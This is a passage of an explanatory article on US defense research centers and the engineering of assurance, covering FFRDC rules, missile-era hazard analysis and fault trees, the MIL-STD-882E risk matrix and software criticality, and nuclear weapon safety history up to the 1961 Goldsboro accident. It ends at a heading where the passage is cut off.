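# Defense Research Centers and the Assurance of AI Systems

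## What defense research centers are and what assurance means

Defense research centers are privately run institutes and university laboratories that give the United States government technical advice on national security under long-term agreements. The best known belong to the RAND Corporation, the Aerospace Corporation, MITRE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University. The group also includes the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Since the Second World War, their staff have helped officials judge whether missiles, nuclear weapons, spacecraft and software are safe enough to use, and some now write methods for judging artificial intelligence.

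Officials want that work to provide assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence someone else can examine, that a system will do what it is required to do and nothing it is forbidden to do. A center's legal form affects whether it can provide assurance, because an assessor needs design data that manufacturers keep from one another and should have nothing of its own to sell. The federal rules for the centers address both points.

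### Federally funded research and development centers

Most of these organizations operate at least one federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run center that works for a government agency under a long-term agreement limiting its other work. This agency, called the sponsor, funds the center, sets its tasks and reviews whether to renew the agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, defines these centers in section *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. An FFRDC meets a "special long-term research or development need" that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively.

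The center gets unusual access to government data, companies' proprietary data, and federal employees and facilities. In return, it must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest. A company would have such a conflict if one division evaluated bids for a rocket that another division hoped to build. The center also may not use its access to compete with private firms. MITRE, which operates six of the centers, writes in its primer *FFRDCs* that this bar on competition most sharply separates an FFRDC from a commercial contractor.

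The council that maintains the regulation posted a plainer rewrite in July 2025, which it announced in *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025). The rewrite, *FAR Overhaul*, moves the definition to subpart 35.4 and keeps its substance. Defense Department contracting officers have used the new text since February 1, 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. ("Department of War" is the name that government documents of 2026 use for the Defense Department.)

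The bar on competition has exceptions. It applies to the center, but the parent organization may still compete through its other divisions. A center may also work for agencies other than its sponsor when the private sector cannot do the job. Three Defense Department centers that function mainly as laboratories may answer solicitations for programs that promote research or technology transfer.

A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor may renew it for up to five more at a time. Before each renewal, the sponsor must assess whether it still needs the work, whether someone else could do it, how well the center has performed and kept its objectivity, and whether its management controls costs. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to renew. Renewal is common. RAND, for example, has operated its Air Force center since 1946 (Gallo, 2026, *Federally Funded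 Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background report for Congress). The sponsor must also have enough expertise of its own to evaluate the center's work, which is difficult because a shortage of that expertise is usually the reason for having the center.

MITRE cites a 2011 policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy that reserves "inherently governmental" work for federal employees and lets the centers do work "closely associated" with it, such as the technical evaluation of bids. Under that policy, engineers at a center can advise that a missile is fit to deploy, but an official has to decide whether to deploy it.

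### University-affiliated research centers and their neighbors

A university-affiliated research center (UARC) is a university laboratory with a long-term Defense Department contract to maintain named technical competencies. No statute defines the category. The department formalized it in 1996, according to its *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*, and only the under secretary for research and engineering can create or end a UARC. There are 15. Like FFRDCs, UARCs have a long relationship with a sponsor, access to sensitive information and a duty to avoid conflicts of interest. Gallo explains that UARCs, unlike FFRDCs, must belong to a university and include education in their mission, and that they have more freedom to compete for public and private contracts. Federal obligations to individual UARCs in fiscal year 2023 ranged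 from $355,000 to $963 million.

Sources do not quite agree on how FFRDCs and UARCs are supervised. Gallo, drawing on congressional auditors, writes that Defense Department FFRDCs differ from UARCs in needing every task approved in advance. According to the Department of Defense page, a UARC's sponsor also approves all of its work.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), founded in 1942, is a UARC and was once an FFRDC. The Navy is its primary sponsor, but its work extends well beyond the Navy. In July 2026 the Air Force gave it a $199 million contract for research and engineering on Sentinel, the missile intended to replace the Minuteman III (Jamison, 2026, *Johns Hopkins APL Secures $199M Air Force Sentinel Contract*).

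Neither kind of center is a government laboratory in the strict sense, like the Naval Research Laboratory, where the scientists are federal employees. Such in-house research is larger, at $49.1 billion in fiscal year 2024 compared with $31.7 billion at FFRDCs, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Performance within Federal Facilities Totaled $49.1 Billion in FY 2024*. But it depends on federal hiring. A Defense Department review of June 2026 covered in-house laboratories, FFRDCs and UARCs. The official who led it considered the whole "fundamentally sound" and wanted better communication among the three groups, according to Bennet (2026) in *OUSW(R&E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&D Reform*. DefenseScoop reported that the same review found the in-house laboratories had lost about 14 percent of their workforce, and that many organizations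 told the reviewers they could not hire.

A commercial contractor has no such difficulty with hiring, but it sells products or services for profit and may use its work on one contract to bid for the next. In ordinary university research, a professor with a defense grant must deliver results on one project but has no duty to keep a team and its equipment ready for whatever the sponsor needs in ten years.

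### Kinds, numbers and money

The Defense Department sponsors ten FFRDCs of three kinds. Five are study and analysis centers, which advise on policy and strategy; RAND's Project Air Force is one. Two are systems engineering and integration centers, which help choose designs, write technical requirements, and test and verify performance. The Aerospace Corporation runs one and MITRE runs the other. The remaining three are research and development laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which build prototypes of new technology. The systems engineering centers are therefore expected to check other people's hardware, although the laboratories have also done a good deal of it.

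The Energy Department sponsors 16 more, including the three nuclear weapons laboratories. These count as research and development laboratories under the same scheme, but their operators can be commercial. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) lists a Honeywell subsidiary as Sandia's operator. The Defense Department allows only nonprofit operators for its own FFRDCs.

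Twelve agencies sponsor 41 FFRDCs in all. The centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, 98.4 percent of it from the federal government, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026). The Energy Department supplied 58.0 percent of the federal money and the Defense Department 22.6 percent. Total spending rose slightly from the year before in current dollars but fell about 2 percent after inflation. The table uses Gallo's figures for federally funded research spending at individual centers in fiscal year 2024.

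| Center | Operator | Sponsor | Kind | Spending ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Air Force | RAND | Air Force | Study and analysis | 47.8 |
| Aerospace FFRDC | Aerospace Corporation | Air Force | Systems engineering | 1,309.8 |
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Defense Department research office | Systems engineering | 1,431.7 |
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT | Defense Department research office | Laboratory | 1,360.6 |
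| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon University | Defense Department research office | Laboratory | 147.4 |
| Sandia | Honeywell subsidiary | Energy Department | Laboratory | 4,584.0 |
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security | Energy Department | Laboratory | 3,918.3 |
| Lawrence Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Energy Department | Laboratory | 2,188.8 |

The weapons laboratories dwarf the rest. Together they spent about $10.7 billion, more than twice the $4.8 billion of all ten Defense Department FFRDCs.

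Congress limits the growth of the Defense Department's FFRDCs. It sets an annual ceiling on their technical staff, which the Department of Defense page most recently lists as 6,053 full-time equivalents. Since 1993, its yearly spending laws have also forbidden the department to establish new FFRDCs, and the newest of the existing ten date from 1984. The ban does not apply to UARCs, the newest of which was established at Howard University in 2023.

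### From wartime laboratories to permanent centers

Before the Second World War, the federal government paid for very little scientific research outside agriculture. The war quickly changed that, according to *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000), a history issued by Sandia. The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development oversaw about $500 million in contracts with universities and companies. It created research centers including APL and MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which worked on radar. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, set up Los Alamos under the University of California, and Sandia later took over the engineering side of weapons production.

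After World War II, the Navy and the new Atomic Energy Commission chose not to absorb the laboratories they inherited, largely because most of the scientists did not want to join the military or the civil service, where they would have had less freedom and lower pay. There was another reason to keep such people outside government. *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), by Congress's former technical advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment, observes that an officer or civil servant could find it hard to judge equipment designed on their own boss's orders.

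RAND began in 1946 as a project inside Douglas Aircraft. Neither the company nor the Air Force liked the arrangement, and RAND became an independent nonprofit in 1948. The systems engineering centers then grew out of two large Air Force programs. One was SAGE, a computerized air-defense network. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which dates from 1951, studied whether the network could work, but MIT was reluctant to do the detailed engineering, so the Air Force created MITRE to do it. The other program was the intercontinental ballistic missile. The Air Force had hired a commercial firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to coordinate the missile contractors, and complaints about its conflict of interest led to the creation of the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation in 1960.

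Dale and Moy counted 23 centers across the government in 1951 and 74 in 1969. Industry objected to the competition, Congress capped spending, and by 1976 the number had fallen to 39. Few of the Defense Department's centers closed. The Office of Technology Assessment found that organizations far more often gave up or lost the FFRDC label and kept operating without it. The government did not adopt a government-wide policy on the centers until 1984, and it added that policy to its purchasing regulation in 1990.

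### Assurance, safety, reliability, security and testing

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function, under stated conditions, for a stated time. Safety is freedom from events that kill or injure people or do other unacceptable damage. A system can have one without the other. A missile that never fires is safe in that it will never launch by accident, but it is unreliable and useless as a weapon. A missile that launches every time the crew turn their keys is reliable, but it is dangerous if it also launches when lightning puts a stray voltage on the firing line.

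Safety and reliability can conflict within one piece of hardware. Suppose a switch in a missile's firing circuit closes on command 99 times in 100 and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of closing by accident over the missile's life. If two such switches are wired in series, both must close before the missile fires. The chance of an unintended firing drops to one in a million if the accidents are independent, but the missile now fires on command only about 98 times in 100. If the switches are wired in parallel, either one can fire the missile. It then fires on command 9,999 times in 10,000, but the chance of an accidental firing roughly doubles, to 2 in 1,000. Someone has to decide how much reliability to give up for a gain in safety. The one-in-a-million estimate is also too low if a single event, such as a lightning strike, can close both switches.

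A system can be unsafe even when every part works as specified. A missile that always meets its specification can still kill its crew if the designers wrote the wrong specification.

Security concerns people who mean harm, such as a thief, a saboteur, or someone who forges a launch order. A missile that never fires may still be insecure, since a thief could take its warhead. Accident statistics are of limited help in assessing security because attackers look for the one path the designers overlooked, while lightning and other accidental hazards don't seek out weaknesses.

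Engineers test a system to get evidence about it, and they can calculate how much evidence the tests provide. If a missile fails with probability *p* on each firing, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. So 300 firings without a failure support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take about three million firings without a failure, each using up a missile. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those tested. For very rare failures, engineers also need other evidence, such as analysis of the design, inspection of the parts, and review by people who did not build the missile.

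Assurance is what people can justifiably believe about the missile based on all this evidence. Suppose two identical missiles come off the same production line, one with complete design and inspection records and one whose records were lost in a fire. They are equally safe, but only the first comes with much assurance. Extensive records don't guarantee assurance, since they may document everything except the flaw that matters. An expert's private conviction is not assurance, however good the expert, because nobody else can check it.

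The second half of the definition, that a system will *not* do what it must not, is usually harder to establish. One successful launch shows that a missile can fire, but a thousand days without an unintended launch don't rule one out on the next day.

"Assurance" has other uses that are easily confused with this one. Gallo describes "contractor assurance systems" at the Energy Department, a way of supervising laboratory operators through information the laboratories collect about themselves. These systems concern management more than the behavior of any weapon.

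Often a contractor or one of the armed services devised an assurance technique for a particular program, and staff at a center then refined it, wrote it down and carried it to the next program. The centers did not invent most of the methods engineers use to build assurance, but they were well placed to improve and spread them because they had long tenure, access to many companies' data and no product of their own to defend. Some industrial knowledge came from the organizations that operated the centers. According to Dale and Moy, the Atomic Energy Commission persuaded AT&T to run Sandia because it wanted the technical skill of Bell Laboratories and the manufacturing experience of Western Electric. Knowledge also spread outward from the centers, which the Office of Technology Assessment credits with pioneering disciplines that universities later taught and consulting firms later sold back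 to the government.

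## Hazard analysis and risk acceptance in the missile programs

### Why the Air Force stopped waiting for accidents

For decades, air forces made new aircraft safer mainly by flying them, investigating the accidents and fixing the causes, a practice engineers called "fly-fix-fly." This worked tolerably for aircraft, which fly often and carry pilots who can notice and report trouble, but it suited intercontinental missiles badly. A missile could stand fueled in its silo for years and would fly only once, so engineers could learn little from routine use about how it might fail. Its propellants could destroy the silo, and an accidental launch could start a war.

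The early silos were dangerous. In December 1960, an elevator failed while lowering a fueled Titan I into a test silo at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, and the missile fell and exploded. According to *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013) by Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during operational testing within 18 months of the fleet entering service. In August 1965, a fire in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, killed 53 workers who were modifying the site, although the missile did not explode.

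Leveson writes that the Air Force had usually blamed aircraft accidents on pilot error, but these missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to faults in design, operations and management. Each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, but nobody was responsible for the safety of a whole missile, and problems at the connections between components and subsystems went unnoticed.

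The remedy was system safety, the practice of finding hazards (conditions that could lead to an accident) across a whole system before it operates and removing or reducing them. The dates only partly support Leveson's account of the missile losses as its origin, because the Atlas F explosions happened in 1963 and 1964, after the Air Force had issued its first system safety requirement. The idea goes back at least to 1946, when the engineer William Stieglitz argued, in a passage quoted in the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000), that manufacturers must design safety into an airplane just as they design in performance.

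### From BSD Exhibit 62-41 to MIL-STD-882

The Air Force's ballistic missile organization in Inglewood, California, opened a system safety office in July 1960. In April 1962 it issued BSD Exhibit 62-41, the first safety specification for a whole weapon system, and republished it that October. The exhibit required contractors to search the system methodically for hazards, classify each one by severity, and submit a safety plan for the Air Force to approve. Designers were to minimize the hazard first, then add safety devices, then warning devices, and rely on special procedures last.

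The exhibit covered only ballistic missiles, and only until the contractor had installed and checked them. It also let other design requirements take priority over safety. That fall, the director of the Minuteman program made system safety a contract deliverable.

A military specification of September 1963, MIL-S-38130, extended the approach to aircraft, spacecraft and electronics. MIL-STD-882 replaced it on July 15, 1969, and applied to all the armed services and to a system's whole life, from first concept onward. The 1963 specification had called for programs to eliminate catastrophic hazards, but the 1977 revision, MIL-STD-882A, allowed a program to keep one if an official judged it unlikely enough. The revision introduced categories of probability and made risk acceptance a criterion. Risk acceptance is a named official's formal decision to operate a system with a stated remaining risk.

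Evidence that system safety prevents accidents is suggestive at best. The handbook compares two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. Through 1981, material failures caused 9.52 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the F-4, which had no formal system safety program, and 5.77 in the F-14, whose airframe had one. The F-14 was also a newer design by a different company, and the Air Force Safety Agency concedes that the figures do not prove the program's merit. Individual discoveries are more persuasive. A safety engineer on the PAVE LOW helicopter found that a loss of voltage in one radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. Two other aircraft types used the same radar system, and the services barred all three from certain low-level missions until engineers corrected the fault.

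### How a fault tree works

The fault tree, the best-known technique of hazard analysis, also came from the Minuteman program. The Air Force wanted to know how likely the launch control system was to fire a missile by accident. H. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories, working with A. Mearns, devised the fault tree for this purpose around 1961, according to a history by Clifton Ericson (1999), a fault tree practitioner. Dave Haasl of Boeing saw its wider value, and Boeing applied it to the entire Minuteman system. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* reprints the method from Bell's September 1962 report.

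An analyst begins with one unwanted event, called the top event, and asks what could directly cause it. The analyst then asks the same about each cause, down to basic events for which a failure rate is available, such as the failure of a single relay. An OR gate connects an event to its causes if any one of them is enough to produce it, and an AND gate connects them if all the causes must be present at the same time.

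Bell's own example was a domestic hot-water tank. The tank ruptures (F) if the relief valve fails to open (A) while the burner stays on. The burner stays on if the temperature sensor fails to signal (B), the controller fails to act on the signal (C) or the gas valve fails to close (D). If multiplication stands for "and" and addition for "or," then

F = A(B + C + D).

Multiplying this out gives AB, AC and AD. These are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events sufficient to cause the top event. All three contain A, so a better relief valve would make each of them less likely. If a cut set had only one member, a single failure could burst the tank.

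Bell applied the same algebra to part of Minuteman's launch circuitry, using a simplified tree of eight basic events, several of which appeared in more than one branch. The tree reduced to H(F + G)(A + C + B(D + E)), which gives eight minimal cut sets, each with three or four members. In that tree, the top event therefore required at least three basic events, always including H.

The algebra matters because multiplying probabilities branch by branch can give the wrong answer. Suppose an accidental launch requires two conditions. The first holds if relay A or relay B sticks, and the second holds if relays A and C both stick. Each relay sticks with probability 1 in 1,000. The probability is about 2 in 1,000 for the first condition and 1 in a million for the second, so multiplying them gives 2 in a billion. But if A and C stick, both conditions hold, so the true probability is 1 in a million,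 500 times higher. Boeing proved that a shared event below an AND gate always makes the uncorrected probability too low, an error that is removed by simplifying the expression before multiplying.

Time matters too, since two faults need only overlap to do harm. If two parts fail at rates λ₁ and λ₂, and their faults last for times τ₁ and τ₂ before someone corrects them, the rate at which both are failed together is approximately

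λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂).

Boeing assumed that a fault caught by normal maintenance lasted 48 hours. If faults in both parts can instead stay hidden for a year, or 8,760 hours each, the sum in the brackets is 17,520 hours. Monitoring one part lowers the sum to 8,808, which only halves the danger. Monitoring both lowers it to 96, and the danger falls by a factor of about 180. A broken warning light is therefore a safety problem even though it cannot cause a launch, and Bell drew a separate fault tree for the system that reported faults to the crew.

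Bell's engineers were wary of their own results and warned of a tendency to place "implicit faith" in numbers once someone had generated them. The warning applied to some of their own conventions. When they could not estimate an event's probability but judged the event extremely unlikely, they set the probability to zero and could drop the branch the event controlled.

### What the technical directors contributed

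The Air Force also had Space Technology Laboratories (STL) as technical director for Minuteman, overseeing the engineering and reviewing the contractors' work. STL had grown out of Ramo-Wooldridge, the firm whose conflict of interest led to the creation of the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation. Aerospace took over much of the Air Force's space and missile work after 1960, but STL stayed on Minuteman.

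STL was studying accidental launch before Bell reported. The *Fletcher Committee Report* (2016), the published papers of a 1961 Air Force review of Minuteman, lists an STL study from that August on increasing protection against inadvertent launch. Under Boeing's plan, Boeing and six other companies each analyzed their own equipment. Boeing combined the results, removed proprietary data from the published reports and sent the analysis to the Air Force and STL every quarter.

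Bell invented the method and Boeing developed it, while STL helped frame the problem and review the answers. STL, like Bell and Boeing, was a company, so the nonprofit centers deserve little credit for the early development of fault trees. The Aerospace Corporation's contribution is easier to see in later standards. For example, the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center (SMC) issued a software development standard for its contractors that consists of the text of an Aerospace report.

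### Two safeguards with a shared weakness

A fault tree gives the right probability only if it includes the events that defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose two safeguards protect against an accidental launch, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million demands.

Suppose that 5 percent of each safeguard's failures come from causes that disable both, such as a flood, a bad batch of parts or a mistake in a maintenance manual. Engineers call this common-cause failure. These shared causes add 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. The other 95 percent of failures disable both safeguards only when they coincide by chance, which adds (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.9 in a million. The total is about 5.1 in 100,000, about fifty times the estimate that assumes independent failures.

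Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes, so a third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help. It would lower the calculated risk from one in a million to one in a billion, but the actual risk would stay near 5 in 100,000. Separating the safeguards would help more, for instance by buying them from different manufacturers and having different crews maintain them.

The 5 percent is also hard to measure. In this example, a shared failure occurs once in 20,000 demands, and engineers would need about 60,000 demands without a shared failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was no higher. They therefore usually have to estimate the share from experience with similar equipment. As a result, a safety estimate of one in a million can depend mostly on an untested judgment about independence.

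### Accepting risk under MIL-STD-882E

The current standard is MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2012). The department amended it in September 2023 and may replace it. By October 2024, a working group had found 62 gaps in it (DeLuca and Vega, *MIL-STD-882E*, 2024). The group also considered adopting a standard from outside government. According to slides from a National Defense Industrial Association conference (NDIA, 2023), it had identified 31 candidates, and any replacement had to have a compatible risk matrix and require formal risk acceptance. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still used MIL-STD-882E's risk levels in an instruction in May 2026.

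Under the standard, which covers only unintended harm, engineers assign each hazard to one of four severity categories. A catastrophic accident could kill or totally and permanently disable someone, do significant, irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in the hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause at least one lost workday or cost at least $100,000, and a negligible one would do less.

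The engineers also choose a probability level. "Frequent" means likely to occur often in the life of an item, and "improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million. The two judgments together determine the risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
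| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated," is for hazards that no longer exist. Warnings, training and protective equipment can never qualify a hazard for this level. As in 1962, the standard ranks remedies from removing the hazard down to signs and procedures. A 2025 engineering paper, *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, criticizes the standard for giving little guidance on which remedies suit which level of risk.

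An official must accept any remaining risk before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Defense Acquisition System* (2015) gave authority to accept high risks to the acquisition executive, the top purchasing official of a military service or defense agency. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, could accept serious risks, and the program manager could accept medium and low risks. A representative of the system's future users must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

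This arrangement identifies who is responsible for each decision, but it has a weakness in how it treats improbable hazards. A hazard that could kill many people counts as a medium risk if engineers rate it improbable. The program manager, who is also responsible for the program's cost and schedule, can then accept the risk without the users' formal agreement.

Accepting hazards one at a time can also obscure their total risk. If a manager accepts 200 catastrophic hazards, each with a probability of one in a million, their combined risk is about 1 in 5,000, far above the usual limit for "improbable." In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) distinguish the risk of each hazard from the total risk and argue that systems in open, unpredictable settings need the total, because nobody can foresee every event there. They also cite the danger of relying on the total alone,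 since a good average can hide unacceptable behavior in particular conditions.

### How the standard grades software

Software does not wear out, and its past failures are a poor guide to its future ones, so *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) doesn't rely on a failure probability for it. Engineers instead assess how much control the software has over a hazard and how severe the resulting accident could be. They combine the two into a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the level of rigor, or how deeply they must analyze and test the software. This process is a mandatory part of the standard. The table shows how the standard treats software that could contribute to a catastrophic accident.

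| Control category | Role of the software | Index | What engineers must analyze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything else to intervene safely | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware but leaves time for intervention, or displays information that calls for immediate action | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
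| Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that need a further action or have independent safeguards | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
| Influential | Supplies information that an operator may use in a decision | 3 | Requirements and architecture |
| No safety impact | Has no control over the hazard and supplies no safety information | 5 | Nothing specific to safety |

The first four categories also require in-depth safety testing. If a program skips the required work on software with an index of 1, the standard treats the resulting risk as high.

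### When nobody can estimate the probability

A new air-defense system might use software that decides without human approval whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and then fires. Its worst accident, shooting down an airliner, would clearly be catastrophic. If the system is the first of its kind, it has no operating record, so the probability of that accident is unknown, and the matrix has no row for an unknown probability.

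Under the standard, engineers who lack data are to use the verbal definitions of probability. If they choose "occasional," the risk is high and the decision goes to the acquisition executive. If they choose "remote," it goes to the program executive officer, and if they choose "improbable," the program manager can accept it. Neither the engineers nor the official who accepts the risk can check whether the chosen word is right. Supporting "improbable" by testing would take about three million representative engagements without a mistake. A cautious program could treat every unknown probability as "frequent," but the standard does not require that.

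The software rules handle this case better. They classify the system as autonomous, assign it an index of 1 and require the most thorough analysis, without needing a probability. They also give designers a reason to reduce the software's control, for example by adding an independent check that can block a shot. But the analysis does not produce a failure rate, so the official who accepts the remaining risk still does not know how large it is.

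The Air Force's handbook defines unidentified risk as real and important but "not measurable," and includes it in the risk that users inherit. An official can sign only for the risks someone has identified, and the form would not show how much risk remains unidentified. That remainder may be small for a familiar aircraft, with decades of similar designs behind it, but it could be most of the risk for the air-defense system.

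### Accidents in which nothing fails

Leveson's main criticism concerns accidents in which every part works. Her example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The probable explanation is that sensors in the landing legs produced a signal when the legs unfolded, and the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still above the ground. Each component met its specification, so making the components more reliable would not have saved the spacecraft. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so it makes no sense to call a valve safe without knowing what it is connected to.

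Boeing's plan shows how fault tree analysis could miss such an accident. The plan assumed a system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated" in which failures occurred at random, and its definition of a fault excluded human intervention. Those rules made sense for calculating how relays and circuits would fail, but they left out design mistakes and operator errors. Leveson warns that a probability calculated this way can breed complacency and draw effort toward the causes that can be measured.

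Practitioners reply that this is a flaw in particular analyses, not in fault trees in general. Ericson lists software, people, procedures and timing among the things a tree can cover, and adds that users must know when and how to apply it. The original notation supports this reply, since Bell included a symbol for an event that is expected to occur in normal operation. An analyst could put "engines stop too early" at the top of a tree for the lander. Below it, an AND gate would join the signal from the unfolding legs to the software's handling of that signal, with no broken part. The method's wide adoption is also some evidence in its favor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, including Haasl, and IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes the technique as a requirement in many current safety standards.

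The practitioners are right that a fault tree can represent the accident. Leveson's objection is stronger when applied to discovering the hazard, because an analyst has to think of the interaction before drawing it, and nothing in a list of component failure rates would suggest it. Her objection also weakens the case for calculating a probability, since, as she points out, if the lander's engineers had known about the false touchdown signal, they would have known enough to change the software.

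## Numerical safety requirements for nuclear weapons

Officials use words such as "remote" and "improbable" to define the risk they will accept for most weapons, but in 1968 the Defense Department set numerical limits for nuclear weapons, and essentially the same limits apply today. Because no test program could show that a weapon meets limits this low, engineers at Sandia had to find another kind of evidence.

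### Always and never

Under the always/never requirement, a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never produce a nuclear explosion otherwise. According to Sandia Lab News (2013), Sandia designed its first purpose-built safety switches in the 1960s based on this requirement.

Safety and reliability conflict in a missile's firing circuit. In the late 1950s, Sandia wanted to add sensors to missile warheads that would keep the arming circuit open until the warhead felt the acceleration of a real launch. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the Army objected that one more switch would make the warhead less reliable. Stevens (2001), the first head of Sandia's weapon safety department, recalls in his memoir, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, that Sandia staff called the sensors "goof-proofers."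 He heard that the Air Force took offense and bluntly told a Sandia manager that it employed no goof-offs.

Safety and readiness also conflict over when to arm the weapon. The last open switch in the arming circuit should close as late as possible, ideally once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target, but crews want as few steps as possible left when the order comes.

Until the late 1950s, the conflict was manageable because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. A crash could set off the bomb's conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion without the core. In 1957, "sealed-pit" weapons began to enter the stockpile with the core permanently inside, and from then on safety depended on switches. At about the same time, the Air Force began keeping loaded bombers on alert around the clock.

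### The first estimates and RAND's 1958 study

Officials first tried to decide what risk the public would tolerate. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* describes a study that set the acceptable number of American deaths from accidental nuclear explosions by comparison with hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. Hellman, a Stanford professor, says he does not necessarily share that premise. Weaver describes what seems to be the same study, but credits it to the Defense Department, and gives its limits as a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb explosion and 1 in 125 for a less powerful atomic bomb. A second study estimated the actual risk, which was tiny for weapons in storage. For weapons loaded on aircraft, it put the chance of an accidental explosion in each decade at one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 percent for an atomic bomb.

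RAND studied the possibility that a person might set off a weapon on purpose. The political scientist Fred Iklé led the work, published in October 1958 as *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. The report proposed locks on the weapons and wider use of environmental sensors. Iklé later recalled, in a passage reprinted on a blog under the title *Nuclear Explosion*, that American weapons had no such locks until 1957 and that one airman with access might have been able to set off a weapon.

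Staff at the weapons laboratories developed the hardware. Donald Wilkes of Sandia had invented a switch that sat inside the weapon and closed only when it received a specific sequence of electrical pulses from outside. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos heard a briefing on the switch in 1960 and soon connected it with congressional worries about who really controlled American weapons in Europe. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons supporting NATO. Stevens writes that Livermore's research on such controls began partly in conjunction with Iklé's work.

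The weapons laboratories use "surety" to cover safety, security and control of use, but Sandia designs the locks and the safety devices separately. A lock should unlock soon after a valid order arrives, while a safety switch should not close until the last practicable moment, so using one switch for both would compromise one purpose or the other.

### Goldsboro, 1961

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs separated from it. One fell free and broke apart on the ground. The other landed by parachute with little damage, but it was the one that came close to exploding. Weaver explains that this bomb had four safety mechanisms, and that the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of them. The fourth, a ready/safe switch set to "safe", kept the firing signal from reaching the explosive.

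The best-known account of how close the bomb came to detonating is a 1969 memo by Parker Jones of Sandia, who wrote that a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) that Jones was reviewing a popular account of the crash, not investigating the accident. Jones corrected major errors in that account, including an exaggerated figure for the bomb's power, but agreed that the bomb had nearly gone off.

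Jones pointed out that, even if the switch did its job in this case, the same kind of switch had failed elsewhere. Crews had flown with it in the armed position because of short circuits or human error. A 28-volt supply from the aircraft operated many such switches, and a damaged aircraft has many loose wires carrying that voltage. Stevens describes a 1962 case in which four bombs unloaded from one alert aircraft all had their switches armed. After a long investigation, a Sandia engineer traced this common-cause failure to a loose nut in a junction box on the aircraft, which had connected an unused radar-heating circuit to an arming line.

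Goldsboro also exposed a limit of environmental sensors, because a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft moves much like one the crew drops deliberately. Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bomb respond better to such an accident, but the kit had not yet reached the Air Force's bombs. The Air Force took that type of bomb off alert until it had installed the change. Stevens knew of no procedure, then or later, for checking that safety modifications reached the weapons promptly.

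### The Walske criteria

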